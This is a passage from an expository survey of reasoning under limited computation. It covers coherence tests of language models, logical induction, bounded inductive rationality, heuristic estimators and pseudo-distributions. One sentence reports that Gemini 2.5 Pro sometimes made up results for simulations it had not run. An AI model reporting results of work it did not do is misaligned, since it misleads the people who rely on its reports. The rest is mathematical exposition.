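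Low incoherence can also be misleading. The largest model was almost perfectly coherent within each format, but it was also nearly certain of most of its answers. A model that assigns probability 1 to A and 0 to not-A is coherent even if A is false.

Dragonevskiy then trained the smallest model with a penalty for the profit an ideal bettor could make by betting against it. For statements and their negations, this reduced the median profit to 0.003, compared with 0.331 for training on factual questions alone. But in two of the four runs, the model became more coherent but less accurate, for example by giving every statement a credence of about 50%. Adding a penalty for squared error on statements whose truth was known mostly prevented this. Over ten runs with both penalties, the median profit was 0.0015 and factual accuracy was 85%, compared with 83% for ordinary training.

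A reasoner can give coherent answers at one moment and still update incorrectly. Filbry and colleagues gave language models a fictional task of identifying a protein from up to six experiments. They gave the models the prior and all the relevant probabilities. When the models couldn't reason step by step before answering, each model's final credence in the true answer averaged at least 30 percentage points below an ideal Bayesian's. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal. In a harder version that required numerical simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes made up results for simulations it had not run, but it matched the ideal once it could run code.

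### What inconsistent updates cost

Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, calculate how much a bettor can gain from a reasoner whose current credences differ from the average of those she expects to have after new evidence. Let D be the largest difference, across all events, between the probability she gives an event now and the average probability she expects to give it later. The bettor can impose a sure loss of at most a fraction D/(1 + D) of the reasoner's wealth.

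Suppose her credence in A is 60% today, but her possible credences tomorrow average 50%. A bettor sells her a $1 bet on A for $0.60 and agrees to buy it back tomorrow at her new price. Side bets on the evidence, which she considers fair, bring the amount she gets back to exactly $0.50 in every case, so she loses $0.10. But before the bets cancel, they could cost her as much as $1.10. If she has only $1 to cover them, the bettor must divide all the stakes by 1.1, and she loses about 9% of her wealth.

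Reason and colleagues tested approximate statistical models and neural networks rather than language models. Their *incoherence ratio* compares how far a model's forecasts systematically shift after an update with how much the updated forecasts vary. Calculating it requires only the model's own forecasts and updates, not the exact posterior.

Several standard formulas for the value of new data can be used to choose which data to collect next. They agree when a model is coherent but can disagree when it isn't. With one formula, a mean-field regression model chose worse data than random selection would have, but with another it nearly matched exact inference.

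In 1,000 simulated problems, two of the formulas disagreed on 26% to 80% of the decisions made by eight approximate models. Models with a higher incoherence ratio generally had more distorted estimates of the value of data, but the ratio did not predict how much a disagreement increased log loss, which depended mainly on the model's accuracy. Two of the models were about equally incoherent, but each disagreement added 0.043 bits of log loss for one and only 0.005 for the other, which was more accurate.

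## Can a reasoner who has not worked out all of logic avoid exploitation?

Even a careful reasoner can be incoherent because she hasn't finished a calculation. Before anyone has computed the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of pi, a credence of 10% that it is a 7 seems sensible, but the axioms of probability don't allow it. Arithmetic determines the digit, so if it is a 7, a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of that as she is that 1 + 1 = 2, and if it isn't, her credence must be zero. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) traces recognition of this problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

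A reasoner who hasn't computed the digit, and gives each of the ten possibilities a credence of 10%, will buy or sell for $10 a bet that pays $100 if the digit is 7. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can exploit her. If it is 7, he buys the bet from her and gains $90. If it isn't, he sells her the bet and keeps the $10. But her credences sum to 1, so a bookmaker who hasn't computed the digit can't find a set of bets that he knows will make a profit.

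Even coherence limited to the logic of "and", "or" and "not" would be too much to require. Suppose someone gives a credence of 1 to a long formula of yes-or-no variables. That credence is coherent exactly when some assignment of true and false to the variables makes the formula true, so checking it means solving a satisfiability problem. Checking a set of credences for coherence is therefore NP-hard, and for statements of arithmetic, no algorithm can do it in every case.

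### Early proposals

In 1967, the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed that a person's credences need only respect the logical relations she knows about. She may then keep her 10% credence until she learns what the digit is. This rule does not protect her against a bookmaker who knows more logic than she does. Garrabrant and colleagues add that relaxing the rules until a proof appears does not specify which credences she should have before then.

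In 1983, Daniel Garber proposed treating "this theory implies that observation" as a basic statement with its own credence. Einstein's discovery that general relativity implied the anomaly in Mercury's orbit then counts as new evidence, which Bayes' rule can handle. But Garber's reasoner must still be certain of every truth that follows from the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" alone. Haim Gaifman suggested in 2004 that a reasoner's credences should be coherent only over a limited set of statements, and only as far as limited deduction can check. Her credences then depend on which statements she is considering.

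Skipper and Bjerring (2022), in *Bayesianism for Non-ideal Agents*, object that some proposals replace logical omniscience with another idealization, while others give up all logical competence. Their own model counts steps of reasoning. If B follows from A in five steps, a person with 70% credence in A can reach a credence of at least 70% in B by taking those steps. The model describes what a competent person can infer, but not what she should believe about a digit that would take a trillion steps to work out.

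### Prices, proofs and traders

*Logical induction*, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, protects a reasoner only against bookmakers whose own computation is limited. It treats her credences as prices. If she has a credence of 10% in a statement, she will buy or sell for 10 cents a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the following happens:

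1. A theorem prover adds to a public list of proved statements. The list might contain every theorem of arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters.
2. Each trader submits an order, which specifies how many shares of each statement it will buy or sell at any given prices. A trader is a computer program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of n.
3. The reasoner sets her prices, and the trades go through.

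Many shares will be in statements that the list hasn't settled, so we value a trader's holdings in every possible world. A possible world assigns true or false to every statement in a way that is consistent with the list under the rules for "and", "or" and "not". A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the value of its holdings across these worlds never falls below some fixed level but has no upper limit. The *logical induction criterion* is that no polynomial-time trader exploits the reasoner. A reasoner who meets it is a *logical inductor*.

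Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem joins the list on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50. From then on, the trader gains 50 cents every day, so the reasoner fails the criterion.

A trader can also profit from statements that are never proved or disproved. Suppose arithmetic proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list of proved statements, at least one of the two is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the reasoner keeps offering these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit.

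### How the algorithm sets prices

The reasoner has to choose prices that leave the traders without a profit, even though the traders respond to those prices. This can be impossible if traders react abruptly. For example, the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents" refers to its own price. If the price is below 50 cents, the statement is true and worth buying. At 50 cents or more, it is false and worth selling. A trader that switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would therefore profit at any price.

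Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require each order to change continuously with the prices. For example, a trader might buy a full share at 49 cents, buy less and less as the price approaches 50 cents, do nothing at exactly 50 cents, and sell a full share at 51 cents.

Against a single trader, the reasoner could raise the price of whatever the trader wants to buy and lower the price of whatever it wants to sell, keeping every price between zero and $1. Because the trader's orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys only shares that cost $1 and sells only shares priced at zero, so it can't gain in any world. The algorithm searches through fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, which keeps its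 total gain below $1.

The algorithm combines all the traders into a single fund. A computer can list every polynomial-time trader, and the kth one joins on day k. The fund contains copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and it divides the trades of the kth trader's copy with budget $b by 2^(k+b), so all the copies together can never lose more than $2. If some trader could exploit the reasoner, a copy with a large enough budget could too, and its unlimited gains would eventually outweigh the other copies' losses. But the reasoner sets her prices to keep the fund's gains below $1, so no trader can exploit her.

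### Learning that something is provable before the proof arrives

Suppose a program takes a whole number as input, and its running time grows enormously with that number. It always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no single proof covers every input. For each n, the statement that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n is quick to write down and can be proved by running the program, but the proof may take far more than n days to appear. According to one of the main theorems, a logical inductor's credence in the nth statement on day n approaches 1 as n grows. The same holds for any sequence of provable statements that a polynomial-time program can write down.

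Suppose the theorem fails, so that on infinitely many days the day's statement costs less than 80 cents. A trader can buy one share on each of those days unless it is still waiting for a proof of a statement it bought earlier. Every statement in the sequence is provable, so each share is eventually worth $1 in every possible world, and the trader gains at least 20 cents. The trader never has more than 80 cents at risk, but its gains grow without limit, which the criterion forbids. So the price is below 80 cents on only finitely many days, and the same argument works for 99 cents or any other price below $1.

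The rules require this trader's orders to vary continuously with the price, so it buys nothing at 90 cents, a full share at 80 cents and a fraction in between. It still earns at least 10 cents per share. The trader must also run quickly, so it may detect a proof only some time after the proof joins the list, which delays its next purchase but doesn't reduce its gain.

### Other theorems

A similar trading argument shows that each credence converges. If a credence kept falling below 40% and rising above 60% forever, a trader could profit each time by buying below 40 cents and selling above 60 cents. The limiting credences are coherent, with every provable statement at 1 and every refutable one at 0. A statement that the axioms neither prove nor refute has a limiting credence strictly between 0 and 1. If its price fell towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, one at 25 cents,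 one at 12.5 cents and so on, collecting unlimited shares for a total of $1.

A logical inductor learns to respect many logical relations long before its credences reach their limits. Suppose it considers a sequence of groups of three statements, and exactly one statement in each group is provably true. The sum of its credences in each group approaches 1 as the sequence goes on, even while it cannot tell which statement is true. It also learns to give a credence of about 10% to the statement that a far digit of pi is a 7, if no fast method can predict where the 7s are, even by using the inductor's own credences.

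The calibration theorem concerns statements that the axioms prove or disprove. Suppose the credences in a sequence of such statements are close to 80% on infinitely many days. If the proportion of true statements on those days converges, it converges to 80%. If it doesn't converge, it still keeps returning close to 80%. Dawid's coherent forecaster only expects to be calibrated, whereas this theorem describes the actual proportion of true statements.

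The exception for proportions that never settle is necessary. Garrabrant and colleagues describe statements in groups of 1, 10, 100 and so on. The statements in a group are all true if a particular distant digit of pi is even, and all false if it is odd. A credence of 50% in each statement is reasonable, but if the group of a million turns out true, at least 90% of the statements so far are true and the forecasts look far too low. The average error does shrink to zero when a fast program can work out each result before the next forecast is due.

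A logical inductor also comes to trust its future credences. Its credence in the nth statement on day n approaches the credence it expects to have later. An ideal Bayesian has this property when it learns from new observations, and a logical inductor also has it when it learns by calculation. Conditional on its later credence in a statement being above 95%, a logical inductor's credence in that statement is at least about 95%, even if it now considers the statement unlikely. This trust holds even for self-referential statements. For example, its credence in "my credence in this statement today is below 80%" approaches 80% so closely that no trader can tell which side of 80% it will be on.

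Conditioning a logical inductor's credences on a further statement, using the ratio in Bayes' rule, still gives a logical inductor, now for the original axioms plus that statement. A logical inductor can also learn from observations. Its limiting credences give every finite sequence of outcomes at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Solomonoff and Levin's mixture gives it. This doesn't conflict with Putnam's argument, because no computer can calculate these limiting credences exactly.

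A logical inductor doesn't follow the rule that makes priors over arithmetic uncomputable, which is that the probability of a statement about all numbers must equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that it holds for the first n numbers. For example, it becomes confident, for any particular length, that no proof of that length derives a contradiction from the axioms of arithmetic, but its credence that no such proof of any length exists stays below 1.

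### What the criterion leaves open

Most of these results hold only in the limit. If we replaced a logical inductor's credences for the first million days with zeros, it would still meet the criterion, because a million days of bad prices can cause only a finite loss. Learning might therefore be slow. If the trader that waits for proofs has to wait a million days for its first share to pay out, the reasoner could misprice every statement in the meantime and lose less than $1 to that trader, although a cleverer trader could profit sooner.

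The permitted losses are finite but can be huge. The fund never gains more than $1, and its other copies never lose more than $2, so the copy of trader k with budget b can gain at most 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a budget of $1, that limit is about $6.3 million for the 20th trader on the list and more than 10³⁰ dollars for the 100th. A bookmaker with more computing power than the traders can gain without limit. For example, if he can calculate distant digits of pi, he can buy shares in the correct digits for 10 cents each and gain 90 cents on every share.

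No algorithm can calculate how long to wait for an accurate credence. Suppose an algorithm could take any provable statement and any level below 1, such as 99%, and name a day after which the statement's credence stays above that level. We could then find out whether any given statement is provable by running two searches at once. One looks for a proof, and succeeds if the statement is provable. The other looks for a level at which the algorithm is wrong, because the credence is at or below that level on some day after the one it named. This search succeeds if the statement is not provable, since its credence then converges to something less than 1. But no algorithm can decide which statements of arithmetic are provable.

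The method is also far too slow to use. To test one candidate set of prices, the algorithm checks the fund's profit under every combination of truth values for the statements the fund trades. With 100 statements, that is up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, as many as calculating a posterior directly would require. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest that a small collection of faster traders, with approximate prices, might work well in a limited field, but they leave this to experiment.

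Their algorithm can't focus on the statements that matter for a decision. In a shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), they also concede that its way of revising credences is not very transparent. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and doesn't estimate how much computation a task will need.

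*Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents the criterion in its original form as one answer to the question of what to believe about unproved statements. Mercier and colleagues wanted a single computable set of credences that naturally reflects the logical relations between statements of arithmetic, but concluded in 2026 that they had not found one. A logical inductor doesn't provide it, because its credences may be incoherent on any given day, and the coherent credences they converge to are uncomputable. Mercier and colleagues suggest spreading credence over "impossible worlds", collections of statements that may contain contradictions, which Skipper and Bjerring's step-counting model already uses.

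### From credences to choices

A logical inductor has credences but doesn't make decisions. Using those credences to choose the option with the highest expected payoff fails, because the logical induction criterion doesn't control beliefs about what would follow from something that never happens. If the reasoner is sure she won't take an option, she may have absurd beliefs about its payoff, and these beliefs may be the reason she never takes it. The commuter who never tried the new route had a similar problem. Occasional random choices would help, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, don't think rationality should require them.

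Their theory applies the market idea to choices directly. In each round, the reasoner chooses an option, estimates its reward and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. She considers a set of hypotheses, each of which is a fast program that recommends an option and promises a reward. She is rational in their sense if she meets two conditions:

- In the long run, her estimates don't exceed her rewards on average.
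- If a hypothesis promises more than her own estimate in infinitely many rounds, she keeps testing it by following its advice, and its rewards in those tests fall short of its promises by a total that grows without limit.

Suppose a reasoner repeatedly chooses between an option that always pays 0.6 and one that pays a different distant binary digit of pi each round, which is 0 or 1. Standard decision theory only prescribes computing the digit. Consider a hypothesis that recommends the sure payment and predicts a reward of 0.6. This prediction is always correct, so no test can count against the hypothesis, and from some point on she must estimate her reward to be at least 0.6. Since she is not allowed to overestimate, her rewards must also average at least 0.6. If no fast method predicts the digits, she can achieve this only by taking the sure payment in almost every round.

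If the sure payment is 0.4 instead, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises 0.49 will on average do better than it promised. The same is true of hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so she must average at least 0.5, which means choosing the digit almost every time.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such a reasoner with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if that is less. The highest bidder makes the decision, pays its bid and receives the reward, so hypotheses that promise too much run out of money. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance in each round, so it can always bid again later. The allowance shrinks over time, but its sum grows without limit. In one version, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. The reasoner's total overestimate of its rewards can't exceed the total allowance paid to all hypotheses, which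 in this version is about 16 after 10,000 rounds, or 0.0016 per round.

This guarantee is useful at a finite time, but it limits only how much she overestimates. She may take far longer to find a good option. The tenth hypothesis would need more than 10²⁵ rounds before it could bid 0.6 from its allowance alone, although it could reach that bid sooner by winning rounds with lower bids.

The theory gives some protection against exploitation. If a fast program can always find an option that is sure to pay at least some amount, the reasoner's average reward in the limit is at least the average of those amounts. So a bookmaker can't keep taking a fixed amount per round from a reasoner who could decline the bets, but the reasoner's total loss may keep growing as long as the average loss shrinks to zero. By contrast, a logical inductor's total loss to any one polynomial-time trader is bounded, provided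 that the trader's own possible losses are bounded too.

The theory also covers problems in which logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose option A pays 0.5, and option B pays 1 if the reasoner's own program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. A logically omniscient reasoner would know her choice in advance. If she knew she would choose A, B would be better, and if she knew she would choose B, A would be better. A reasoner who meets the two conditions learns to take A, because a hypothesis that recommends A and predicts a payoff of 0.5 is always right.

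The auction takes only slightly longer to run than the hypotheses it considers. Except in trivial cases it must take longer, because otherwise a hypothesis could compute the reasoner's choice and recommend something else, much as the weather in Putnam's example is the opposite of whatever a computable forecast predicts.

When two such reasoners play a game against each other, they can settle into almost any pattern of play that gives each more than it could secure alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, they may learn to cooperate, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. The two conditions also don't require anything like coherence, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version could require it. They conjecture that logical inductors combined with pseudorandom choices could be used to build this kind of reasoner.

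## Can estimates that assume independence by default be given guarantees?

A logical inductor gives weight to a type of argument only after it has predicted well. Mathematicians often judge an argument directly, by working out what a problem's structure suggests about a quantity they can't compute. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) asked whether a precise procedure could do the same. They start from the *presumption of independence*. If we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, we multiply them to estimate the probability of both, and we revise the estimate if someone points out a connection.

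### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. About 1/ln N of the numbers near N are prime, or one in 21 when N is a billion. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for about one number in 429, so there would be about 2.3 million pairs below a billion.

But the two statements are connected. Every prime above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Divisibility by 3 lowers that chance. A random number has a 2/3 chance of not being a multiple of 3, but x + 2 has only a 1/2 chance if x is a prime above 3, so the estimate is multiplied by 3/4. The factors for larger primes are closer to 1. Together, these corrections raise the estimate by about 32%, to 3.1 million. The true count is 3.4 million, and almost all the remaining gap is because primes are more common among smaller numbers than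 near a billion.

The estimate grows without limit as N grows. If we also treat the pairs as independent of one another, the probability that there are infinitely many twin primes is 1, though as of 2022 nobody had proved that there are. But the same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that x and x + 1 are both prime for infinitely many x, when the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. These probabilities account for chance but not for connections that nobody has noticed yet.

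Some connections are much harder to notice. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the presumption of independence gives a probability of 1 that some positive whole numbers solve it. Careful analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one, and there are no small ones, so the probability falls to 0. For a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴, the same method predicts infinitely many solutions, spread very thinly. In 1988, Noam Elkies disproved Leonhard Euler's 1769 conjecture that there were none.

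### Correcting for a connection

Suppose x, y and z are independent fair bits, each equal to 0 or 1. The statements "x and y are both 1" and "x and z are both 1" each have probability 1/4. Treating them as independent gives a probability of 1/16 that both are true, which is too low because both depend on x. If x is 1, the statements are independent and each has probability 1/2, so both are true with probability 1/4. If x is 0, both are false. Since x is 1 half the time, the corrected estimate is 1/8, which is exact.

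In larger problems, a reasoner may know how each pair of quantities is related but have to guess about three at once. One approach is to correct for the pairs and assume no further connection. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C is true, each with probability 1/3. Independence gives all three together a probability of 1/27. It also gives each pair 1/9, when the right answer is zero, and correcting for this changes the estimate for all three to

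1/27 − 3 × (1/9) × (1/3) = −2/27

A reasoner who used this estimate as a betting price would pay someone $7.41 to take a bet that also pays that person $100 if all three are true, so she would lose money whatever happens. Christiano, Neyman and Xu developed a general method of this kind for circuits of logic gates and rejected it because it often gives probabilities below 0 or above 1.

### What a good estimator should satisfy

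A *heuristic estimator* is a program that takes a precisely defined quantity and a set of arguments about it, and returns a best guess. Christiano, Neyman and Xu list six properties it should have:

- It estimates a known constant correctly.
- Its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates, and doubling a quantity doubles the estimate (*linearity*).
- Given a proof that a quantity is at least zero, its estimate is at least zero, whatever other arguments it receives (*respect for proofs*).
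- Irrelevant arguments don't change its estimate.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments doesn't change its estimate.
- If no argument connects two quantities, its estimate of their product is the product of its estimates.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties, and they could define the fourth and sixth only informally.

They deliberately did not require every valid argument to improve the estimate. Suppose A, B and C are each +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a correct proof has made the estimate worse. True evidence can mislead an ideal Bayesian reasoner in the same way. Someone who chooses arguments to mislead the estimator will usually succeed.

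An ideal Bayesian reasoner can't predict the direction in which evidence will move its credences. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) similarly propose that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. Their example is the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. Before calculating any digits, the estimator should count each as 4.5, the average digit, which gives a total of 90. Learning that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5, and learning all twenty brings it to the correct total, 78.

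Before the estimator learns the first digit, its best guess about what it will estimate afterwards should be 90. In general, if Π′ is part of a larger set of arguments Π, and G(Y | Π) is the estimate of Y given Π, then

G(G(Y | Π) | Π′) = G(Y | Π′)

A second property requires the estimator to estimate zero correlation between the error in one estimate and any other estimate based on some or all of the same arguments. If it estimated a nonzero correlation, it could use the other estimate to improve the first.

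An estimator might satisfy the equation by recognising questions about its own later estimates and returning its current estimate. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues leave open whether this trick would still work for an estimator that also satisfies linearity and respect for proofs.

### Achievable properties and conflicts

Neyman proves that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate how often a circuit outputs 1 on random inputs while satisfying both linearity and respect for proofs. Linearity here means that the estimate for a circuit is the average of two estimates, one with some input fixed at 0 and one with it fixed at 1. The algorithm collects the linear constraints that the supplied proofs establish, finds numbers that satisfy them all, and fits a simple additive model of the circuit to those numbers.

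But some of these estimates can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If P ≠ PP, the same assumption as in Liu's first theorem, no polynomial-time algorithm can have both properties and keep every estimate in that range. Requiring estimates to stay in the range is powerful because it would let one proof determine an exponential number of them. Suppose a proof shows that a circuit with n inputs never outputs 1. The estimate for the circuit must then be zero, and by linearity it is the average of the estimates for all 2ⁿ inputs. If none of those can be negative, they must all be zero. So if P ≠ PP, any efficient estimator with both properties will give estimates for some circuits that would expose anyone betting on them to a sure loss.

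An estimator with this defect can still be informative on average. Neyman generated 10,000 random logical formulas with ten variables and five clauses, where each clause is true for seven eighths of all assignments. Treating the clauses as independent gives every formula the same estimate, (7/8)⁵, or 51%. A regression that also included how each variable appeared across the clauses explained 78% of the variance in the true proportion of assignments that satisfy each formula.

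Guarantees about average performance are the natural aim for these estimates. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, points out that judging credences in mathematical statements by their worst case is pointless, because an algorithm that can't solve the problem exactly then does best by always answering one half.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore also considered a property called *accuracy*, which requires an estimator's errors to be uncorrelated with chosen predictors over a collection of similar problems. Suppose the quantities have the form 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent random numbers with an average of zero. The estimate 3b is right on average, but its error, 2a, is correlated with a.

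They found that accuracy is often too hard to compute or conflicts with common sense. For the average product of several correlated Gaussian quantities, computing an accurate estimator of the simplest kind is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. They also studied the permanent, a sum of products of entries in a table of numbers. An estimator based on three predictors was accurate but sometimes gave a negative answer when every entry was positive. A more natural formula avoided negative answers but wasn't accurate. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

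None of these properties ensures that a confident estimate is true. Christiano, Neyman and Xu call an estimator *sound* if, whenever arguments drive its probability for a true statement to zero, some further argument raises it again. Soundness would mean that no general mathematical truth is a pure coincidence. For example, Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4, and mathematicians later found a heuristic explanation. An estimator can be trivially sound, for example by never giving probability zero to anything it can't disprove. Christiano, Neyman and Xu expect that proving an interesting estimator sound would be difficult or impossible.

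### A test against sampling

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of reasoning on neural networks with random weights. The task is to estimate a given network's average output over random inputs. Each layer has n units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and, in the main experiments, replaces negative results with zero.

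The method calculates how each layer changes the distribution of values, instead of averaging the outputs for many sampled inputs. It tracks averages, correlations between pairs of values and, in its more precise versions, correlations among three or four values. It largely ignores correlations among larger groups.

Wu and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of layers, the method can reach a given average squared error with about n times less computation than sampling. The proof assumes that the units apply polynomial functions, the network is wide, and the target error is small. The guarantee is an average over random weights, so the method could still do badly on a particular network.

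In experiments on networks with 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling when the network had two hidden layers (the layers between input and output), and 10 to 100 times as efficient when it had four. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked connections among four values did worse than sampling.

The advantage was especially large for rare events. When there is only enough computation for 5,695 samples, sampling is less accurate than always guessing zero for probabilities below one in 5,695. For probabilities around one in 570,000, the new method's typical error was under 30% of the true value.

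Training a network weakens the guarantee, because training selects weights that work together. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train one small network to imitate another, the method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They conjecture that reasoning from a network's structure can match any other way of estimating its behaviour, if the reasoner also knows how training selected the weights. If they are right, someone could estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play.

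### Beliefs that pass simple tests

A reasoner can choose a class of coherence tests in advance and adopt beliefs that pass all of them, instead of waiting for someone to point out a connection. *Pseudo-distributions* are beliefs of this kind. The standard survey is *Sum-of-squares proofs and the quest toward optimal algorithms* (2014), by Boaz Barak and David Steurer.

A pseudo-distribution of degree d assigns an average to every polynomial of degree at most d in the unknown quantities. The constant 1 must have an average of 1, the average of a sum must be the sum of the averages, and no square may have a negative average. If the reasoner knows that an expression always equals zero, that expression and its multiples must average zero. An actual probability distribution meets these conditions at every degree, but a pseudo-distribution only has to meet them up to degree d.

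*Disordered Systems Insights on Computational Hardness* (2022) illustrates this with a charlatan who claims to have a distribution over three variables x, y and z, each +1 or −1, that always sum to zero. No three such numbers sum to zero, but the claim passes every test of degree 2. The charlatan says each variable averages 0 and each pair has a correlation of −1/2. The square of x + y + z then averages 3 + 6 × (−1/2) = 0, as the claim requires, and no square of a weighted sum of the variables has a negative average.

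A correlation of −1/2 means that two variables differ with probability 75%. A reasoner with these beliefs will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if x and y differ, and the same for each of the other two pairs. She spends $225 but gets back at most $200, because at least two of the three values must be equal.

A test of degree 4 reveals the problem. Let q = 1 + xy + xz + yz. Because x², y² and z² all equal 1, q² simplifies to 4 + 4(xy + xz + yz). Under the charlatan's correlations, the average of q² is 4 + 4 × (−3/2) = −2, but the average of a square can't be negative.

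Finding a pseudo-distribution takes much more computation as its degree d rises. According to *Perturb-and-Project* (2024), an algorithm can find one that approximately satisfies m constraints on n variables in time (n + m)^O(d), provided the constraints have a solution and limit the size of the variables. This time is polynomial for any fixed d. If the variables are +1 or −1, every pseudo-distribution of degree 2n or higher is an actual probability distribution, but finding one then takes time exponential in n.

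In return, the reasoner's beliefs are consistent with every conclusion that has a simple enough proof. A *sum-of-squares proof* uses the known constraints to write an expression as a sum of squares, which shows that the expression can't be negative. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) uses such proofs to establish properties of pseudo-distributions in statistical problems. If a bettor's guarantee of a profit has a proof of degree at most d, the bettor can't exploit a pseudo-distribution of degree d. In the charlatan's case, the bettor needs a proof of degree 4.

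*A Nearly Tight Sum-of-Squares Lower Bound for the Planted Clique Problem* (2016) interprets pseudo-distributions as the probabilities that an observer with limited computation would assign. In the planted clique problem, someone connects pairs of points at random, then secretly picks a large group and connects all its members to one another. The finished diagram determines which points are in the group, so an ideal Bayesian reasoner would be practically certain about each one. A limited observer may be unable to find the group and can reasonably assign intermediate probabilities. But similar probabilities also pass the consistency checks that define pseudo-distributions when the diagram is purely random and has no such group, so passing them doesn't show that the group exists.

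### Which checks each approach covers

A pseudo-distribution of degree d passes every test in its class, including tests nobody has thought of. A heuristic estimator that respects proofs has to account only for the proofs it is given, but these needn't have low degree. If it starts with the charlatan's correlations, it can keep them until it is given a proof that two of the three values must be equal, and then it has to change them. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues draw a similar contrast with Barak's earlier work on estimates that look reasonable to a large, fixed class of observers. They hope that an estimator can handle a much wider range of arguments if it has to account only for those it is given.

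More than one set of beliefs can pass the tests. If the reasoner knows only that x, y and z are each +1 or −1, its beliefs pass at degree 2 whether the three pairwise correlations are all −1/2, all 0 or all 1. A reasoner that presumes independence chooses 0.

Pseudo-distributions offer more protection against impossible probabilities. For variables that take the values +1 or −1, a pseudo-distribution of degree 2k gives any k of them a genuine joint distribution, so no set of bets on those k variables alone can guarantee a loss. Bets on more variables may still guarantee one. Neyman's estimator handles circuits with any number of inputs in polynomial time, but it may give even a single circuit a negative probability.

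## Can calibration replace Bayesian rationality when reasoners try to agree?

A reasoner can learn from other people's credences, which reflect evidence and calculations that she lacks. Aumann proved that two ideal Bayesians with the same prior can't knowingly disagree, but applying the theorem directly takes far more computation than people or computers have. A newer approach replaces Bayes' rule with calibration, which requires only that forecasts match observed frequencies.

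### Announcing credences in turn

Aumann's theorem requires the two people's credences to be *common knowledge*, meaning that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end. Exchanging credences once usually isn't enough, because each person then has a reason to revise her own. In 1982, the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that two people who keep announcing their revised credences in turn will reach agreement if the number of possible states is finite.

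Suppose someone draws a random number from 1 to 9, and Alice and Bob want to know whether it is 3 or 4. Alice learns only whether it is in the range 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Bob learns only whether it is in the range 1–4, in the range 5–8, or 9. Both know these rules. If the number is 1, the conversation goes as follows:

1. Alice knows that the number is 1, 2 or 3, so she announces a credence of one third. She would have announced zero for 7, 8 or 9, so both now know that the number is at most 6.
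2. Bob knows that it is between 1 and 4, so he announces one half. He would have announced zero for 5 or 6, so both now know that it is at most 4.
3. Alice again announces one third. If the number were 4, she would now be certain of it, so Bob can rule out 4.
4. Bob announces one third, and they agree.

It is now common knowledge that the number is 1, 2 or 3. In general, let C be the set of states that remain possible given what is common knowledge. We can divide C into the cases Alice can tell apart. Her credence is the same number p in each, so the probability of the statement given C is also p. We can also divide C into the cases Bob can tell apart, and if his credence is q in each, the probability of the statement given C is q. Since they share a prior, p equals q.

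When common knowledge is only approximate, the two credences may differ, but *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) bounds the difference.

### Reasoners who make mistakes

Limited computation seems an obvious explanation for why people disagree so often. In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, Hanson (2003) considers people who share a prior and want to follow Bayes' rule but make errors. Each estimate is the ideal Bayesian one plus an error, which may vary from case to case in any way. Hanson assumes only that these people understand a few simple consequences of making errors. For example, someone who thinks her estimates are 5 percentage points too high on average should lower them. After all such corrections, she should think her average error is about zero.

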